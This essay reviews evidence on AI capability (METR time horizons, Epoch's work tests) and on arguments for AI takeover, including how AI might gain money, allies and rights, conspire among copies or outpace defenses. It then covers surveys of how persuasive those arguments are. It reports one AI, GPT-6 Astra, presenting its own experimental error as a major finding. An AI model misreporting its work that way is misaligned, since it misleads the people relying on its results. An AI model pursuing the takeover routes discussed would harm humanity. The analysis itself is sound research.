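METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a widely cited measure of AI ability. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve relating an AI agent's chance of success to that time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On METR's original plot, horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An update in November 2026 added tasks that take humans far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's account of its latest tests, that the abilities models need for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

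The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a plausible error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model with a measured horizon of 10 hours could have a true horizon of anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

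Time horizons are weak evidence about headroom. A model with a 10-hour horizon still fails half the tasks that take humans that long, and time horizons measure how much human work AI can do rather than how far human work falls short of the best possible. They are also weak evidence about humans with AI tools, because METR assigns each task a fixed number of human hours, while a person whose tools keep improving would need fewer hours each year.

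Models do worse when success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at these harder-to-check tasks too, and METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on work inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

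The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design and research planning, and graded them as it would grade employees. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements, as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about those models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

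These scores slightly understate AI's ability, because Epoch had removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that task, so its standard comes from people who already use AI for some of their work. Of the results here, this is the closest to the comparison AI Impacts asks for, and for now the humans do better. A person can fix the mistakes in a model's draft, while the model alone produces work that Epoch would reject or send back. METR's study of Anthropic also concerns people who use AI, but it compares their progress with the company's earlier pace, not with AI working alone.

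An AI system can be good at such tasks without having the power to take control from humans. Testers give the model a computer, tools and instructions, and nobody tries to stop it. A system trying to take control would have to get resources and permissions from people who might refuse.

### Money, allies and legal rights

AI Impacts notes that many things besides intelligence bring power, and that AI systems may not have them. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from the knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built, and from his place in society.

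A system slightly smarter than any person should not be expected to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. Grace allows an exception for problems that depend on the single best mind. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10, an AI system that solves a 10 has outperformed all of humanity despite being only slightly better than the best mathematicians.

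AI systems can read most of what people have written, and Grace guesses that they will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. But they may have no right to own property, vote or make contracts, and people may refuse them important jobs because nobody can verify their goals. If they work without pay, the wealth they produce goes to their owners.

Whether AI systems come to control most of the world's wealth can depend more on who keeps their earnings than on whether they are more intelligent than humans. Suppose AI systems control 1% of the world's wealth and increase it by 10% a year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. They would hold half of the world's wealth after about 70 years, or after about 20 if their wealth grew by 30% a year. But if their owners took nine-tenths of the 10% gain, the wealth under AI control would grow by just 1% a year and its share would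 shrink.

Grace also doubts that the more intelligent side usually wins. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. One could reply that people differ too little in intelligence for the income figures to be much evidence about AI, but Grace answers that in chess, at least, the gap between mediocre and top human players is large compared with the gap between mediocre play and random moves.

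Her examples still involve animals that cannot plan a rise to power and people who mostly do not want one. A system that did want power could try to persuade people to give it the legal rights, allies and trust it lacked. Grace herself describes a future in which AI systems have no property or vote, but argue so movingly that they are an oppressed minority that there is a constant risk of people handing them power. Owning an AI system does not protect people who follow its advice on everything. The objection works best against the gradual route, and only while people keep making the important decisions.

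### A moving threshold

Defenders of the argument reply more generally that AI slightly better than humans may be unable to take over, but developers will keep building more capable systems because people want things that are harder to achieve than a takeover, such as an end to all disease. Since some level of capability would be enough to disempower humanity, they conclude that AI will reach that level sooner or later.

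A counterargument is that the level of capability AI systems would need to take control rises over time. Humanity will get better at controlling AI as it gains experience, and some AI systems can help to restrain others. In the 16th century, a force that began with 168 Spanish soldiers conquered the Inca Empire. With modern weapons, a much smaller force could probably defeat the same empire. Yet no single soldier today can take over a small city, because everyone else has modern weapons too.

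Suppose a takeover would require 16 times the capability of today's best systems, on some suitable scale, and that AI capability doubles every year. If the requirement stays fixed, AI reaches it in 4 years. If the requirement doubles every two years, AI reaches it in 8 years. If the requirement doubles every year, AI never reaches it. The reply from the argument's defenders is therefore correct only if AI improves faster than humanity's defenses. The defenders expect this to happen because people learn slowly. An intelligence explosion would leave people almost no time to learn.

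With AI helpers, the defenses could improve as fast as AI does, provided the helpers do not side with the systems they are guarding against. Copies of one system may cooperate easily, but a conspiracy is hard to organize in secret, and many military coups fail because the plotters cannot rely on one another. Training AI systems to be more cooperative could make them better assistants, but it could also make them better at conspiring, so it is unclear whether such training makes people safer.

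### Corporations

The argument also seems to apply to corporations, which have not ended the world. Grace reruns it with "corporation" in place of "AI system":

- I. Corporations are goal-directed. They make plans and investments in order to earn money.
- II. Their goals conflict with human welfare. Nobody can write all of human values into a company's charter, and the wiki's own example of a dangerous objective, "increase company.com revenue", is one that real companies pursue.
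- III. Large corporations can do far more than any individual, so those with bad goals will take control of the future.

Few people accept the conclusion, so something must block it. There are several candidates:

| Difference | How it restrains a corporation | Would it restrain AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | Employees can refuse, resign or report crimes, and they need a livable world | Not if AI does the work |
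| Limited intelligence | A company's ideas are only as good as its people's | Not if AI is well beyond human ability |
| Slow coordination | Staff want different things and spend much of their time reaching agreement | Less, if many copies share a goal |
| Law | Courts, regulators and tax authorities can punish the company | Partly, through the AI's owners |

Defenders rely mainly on the first three. A corporation contains a small fraction of humanity, its members only partly share its goals, and hiring more people makes coordination harder. It has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else. AI might have one, since developers can improve and copy it. This is a good answer for AI far beyond human ability, but the comparison with corporations is still reassuring for AI that is only slightly superhuman and controlled by human owners.

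A LessWrong reader of AI Impacts' list rejected the premise of the comparison with corporations, writing that some corporations could obviously pose an existential risk if left unchecked. The reader mentioned Exxon, which suppressed its own research on climate change, and the companies that ignored signs that leaded gasoline was dangerous. When asked for a probability, the reader declined to give one, and could not describe exactly how a corporation would cause a global catastrophe. The companies in these examples did great harm for profit, but nothing close to causing extinction. The examples do support the view that outside checks, rather than good goals, keep corporations tolerable.

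Another reader asked why the same checks would not work on AI. The reply was that governments already struggle to tax multinational companies, which can afford large teams of accountants, and that an AI system could put far more intelligence into finding loopholes. A corporation that replaced its staff with AI would have that intelligence as well as the money, contracts and legal standing that an AI system lacks on its own, and it would no longer have employees who could refuse an order.

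## How readers rated the argument

Grace and Young polled readers of their list and surveyed about 570 members of the American public to learn how convincing other people found their ten arguments. The reader polls reached a much narrower group, since everyone who voted had already chosen to read a post about existential risk.

### Polls on the blog and LessWrong

The AI Impacts blog post has a poll under each argument. On LessWrong, readers voted on all ten arguments by choosing one of four answers to the question "do you find this argument compelling?" One reader was surprised that expert opinion came out as least compelling. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (September 2024), Grace and Young's account of their survey, gives no totals from either poll, so it doesn't show how these readers ranked the arguments.

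Votes on whether an argument was "compelling" would be hard to interpret even with full totals. A reader of the AI Impacts blog complained that the polls did not separate whether existential risk is possible from whether it is likely. This reader judged likelihood and often voted no. The arguments also differ in the strength of their conclusions. The summary of the competent-agents argument ends with AI controlling most of the future, while the conclusion of the argument from expert opinion is only that typical experts put the risk at around 0.4% to 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could reject the competent-agents argument and accept the one from expert opinion.

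In the LessWrong discussion of AI Impacts' list, readers asked for a more quantitative scale, perhaps in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose an argument doubles a person's odds of catastrophe:

| Probability before | Probability after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 11% | 20% | 9 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
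| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The argument is equally strong evidence in each case, but the rise in percentage points depends on the person's starting probability. Odds have drawbacks too. Commenters thought people might find them too hard to assign, and the ten arguments overlap, so nobody could simply multiply their effects.

Another LessWrong reader called the listed counterarguments "consistently bad" and offered replacements. One was that AI helps countries cooperate, for example by spotting treaty violations in satellite images. Another was the point about AI's grasp of human motives.

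### The survey of the public

Grace and Young recruited participants through Positly, an online service that supplies people for surveys, and selected them only for being in America. They ran four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Each participant went through the same steps:

1. They gave their P(doom), meaning their probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment.
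2. They read one of eleven passages. Ten were the arguments on the list, and the eleventh was a placebo.
3. They said whether they understood the passage and what they thought of it.
4. They rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5.
5. They gave their P(doom) again and could add further thoughts.

Before reading a passage, participants put P(doom) at 24% on average, with a median of 11%. In the main round, 65% of them gave the same answer afterwards, 20% gave a higher one and 15% gave a lower one. The average rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. For someone who starts at 24%, that rise multiplies the odds by only about 1.07. Each passage's average rating was between 2 and 3.

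Grace and Young called the survey "small and scrappy" and reported no significance tests, but their figures allow a rough one. About 100 people raised their P(doom) and 75 lowered it. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.07). This is only weak evidence that the passages raised P(doom).

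The evidence for ranking the arguments is even weaker. The arguments that raised P(doom) the most were human non-alignment (AI might give some people the power to impose a future others would hate), catastrophic tools (AI might help people develop other dangerous technologies) and loss of control via speed (AI might make events too fast for people to steer). The competent-agents argument was in the next group, along with the second species argument, which compares AI's future dominance to human dominance over animals, and loss of control via inferiority, in which people hand their decisions to more competent AI systems.

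AI Impacts describes the top-rated group as arguments about normal human processes getting out of hand, and the next group as arguments about bad new agents. People might respond better to the first group because they can accept those arguments without believing that AI will have harmful goals. But each passage had only about 45 readers, so a few different answers could have changed the ranking. At the overall rates, about 9 of those readers would have moved up and 7 down. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average for 45 people would have a standard error of 1.5 points, which is larger than the average rise.

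Answering the P(doom) question also requires a forecast, so a participant could accept the wiki's version of the argument, which assumes inaction, without changing their answer.

### The control argument

Grace and Young called the placebo a control argument. They introduced it in the same words as the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was third worst at raising P(doom) but third best on the "compelling" scale.

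The placebo's finish in the top three shows a problem with the scale. Someone who thinks that AI will produce a lot of music can truthfully call that passage compelling without seeing any threat to humanity in it. The result does not show that people preferred the placebo to the real arguments, since the placebo would still have a 27% chance of finishing in the top three if all eleven passages were equally compelling.

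Other answers were hard to reconcile. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their P(doom) from 26% to 0%.

Changes in P(doom) can also mislead. The argument from expert opinion ranked last at raising it, below even the passage about music. A commenter on AI Impacts' post pointed out that the expert opinion passage gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates. A participant who started at 24% and trusted the experts would have good reason to lower their answer, so a fall could mean that the passage had convinced them.

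### Counterarguments and answer formats

In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Participants often called the argument fairly compelling and then lowered their P(doom). Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their P(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. This imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance (two-sided sign test, p ≈ 0.01). In two later rounds without counterarguments, P(doom) rose overall.

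The counterarguments are the most likely cause of the difference, though Grace and Young removed them between rounds instead of assigning them at random within one round. If the counterarguments were as weak as the LessWrong critic thought, people may have reacted more to the presence of objections than to their quality. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which might cancel this effect and help people understand the argument better.

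Participants typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button for a range. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower starting estimates. Young thinks the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Those who used sliders both raised and lowered their answers more often, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice.

The buttons also make the size of a change uncertain. Grace and Young converted each range to roughly its geometric mean, which is about 2% for the 1–5% button and 11% for the 5–25% button. A participant who went from 4% to 6% would count as rising about 9 points, while one who went from 6% to 24% would count as unchanged.

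### What AI experts accept

The public survey measured reactions to whole arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people who work on or study AI about individual claims, several of which closely match the argument's premises. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Claim | Premise it bears on | Share who agreed | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
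|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals or drives of their own | I | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | II | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | III | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Safety researchers differed most from other readers on whether people can always turn AI off. The groups nearly agreed on whether AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. But safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, so their averages come from about ten people.

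Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, others as an uncontrollable agent. Those who saw it as a tool tended to know less about AI safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The pattern could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

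Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts to read. One was an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarizes the fear that AI will have the wrong goals. The others were a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing.

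None of the texts clearly changed anyone's beliefs, and Field found no significant difference between their effects. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the study could have missed modest effects. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those with an interest in AI safety may have been more willing to take part.

### Experiments with longer texts and a talk

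A much larger experiment had already found small effects from longer texts. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander asked roughly three thousand of his readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether the world is a simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

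Alexander also asked about separate steps of the argument. Readers' ratings of how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and their ratings of how likely a hostile one was to defeat humans rose from 6.8 to 7.1. These steps resemble premises II and III, and readers found both fairly plausible before they read anything. However, they were regular readers of a blog that often discussed AI, and a commenter suggested that some may have reported more concern out of politeness.

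Alexander found a difference between the AI essays and the placebo, which the public survey's "compelling" ratings did not show. But he found no significant differences among the four AI essays, even with roughly 600 readers for each. This is another reason to doubt any ranking based on 45 readers per passage.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards the participants saw AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they worried more about humans losing control of AI, the outcome closest to the argument's conclusion. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control and testing before and after the reading, so changes in the answers could reflect the wording rather than a change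 in views.

The largest shift in P(doom) came from a live event. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after. Their average P(doom) rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

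| Prior familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin raised counterarguments during the conversation, including that training on human writing might make AI easier to align. The audience's ratings still rose overall, unlike those of the people who read counterarguments in Grace and Young's first round. Soares was there to respond, which fits the commenter's suggestion that each counterargument come with a reply. Kestin and Soares also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which is closer to the wiki's inaction assumption than Grace and Young's question was.

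The study had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their average before the event was about twice that of the American public in 2024. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous.

An argument can change people's beliefs without moving them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which of 18 messages about AI would make 1,063 Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst of the six themes. The method only compares messages with one another, so it cannot show whether the existential risk messages would have moved people to act if shown alone.

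Worry about existential risk does not seem to reduce worry about present harms. In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about the harm AI already does.
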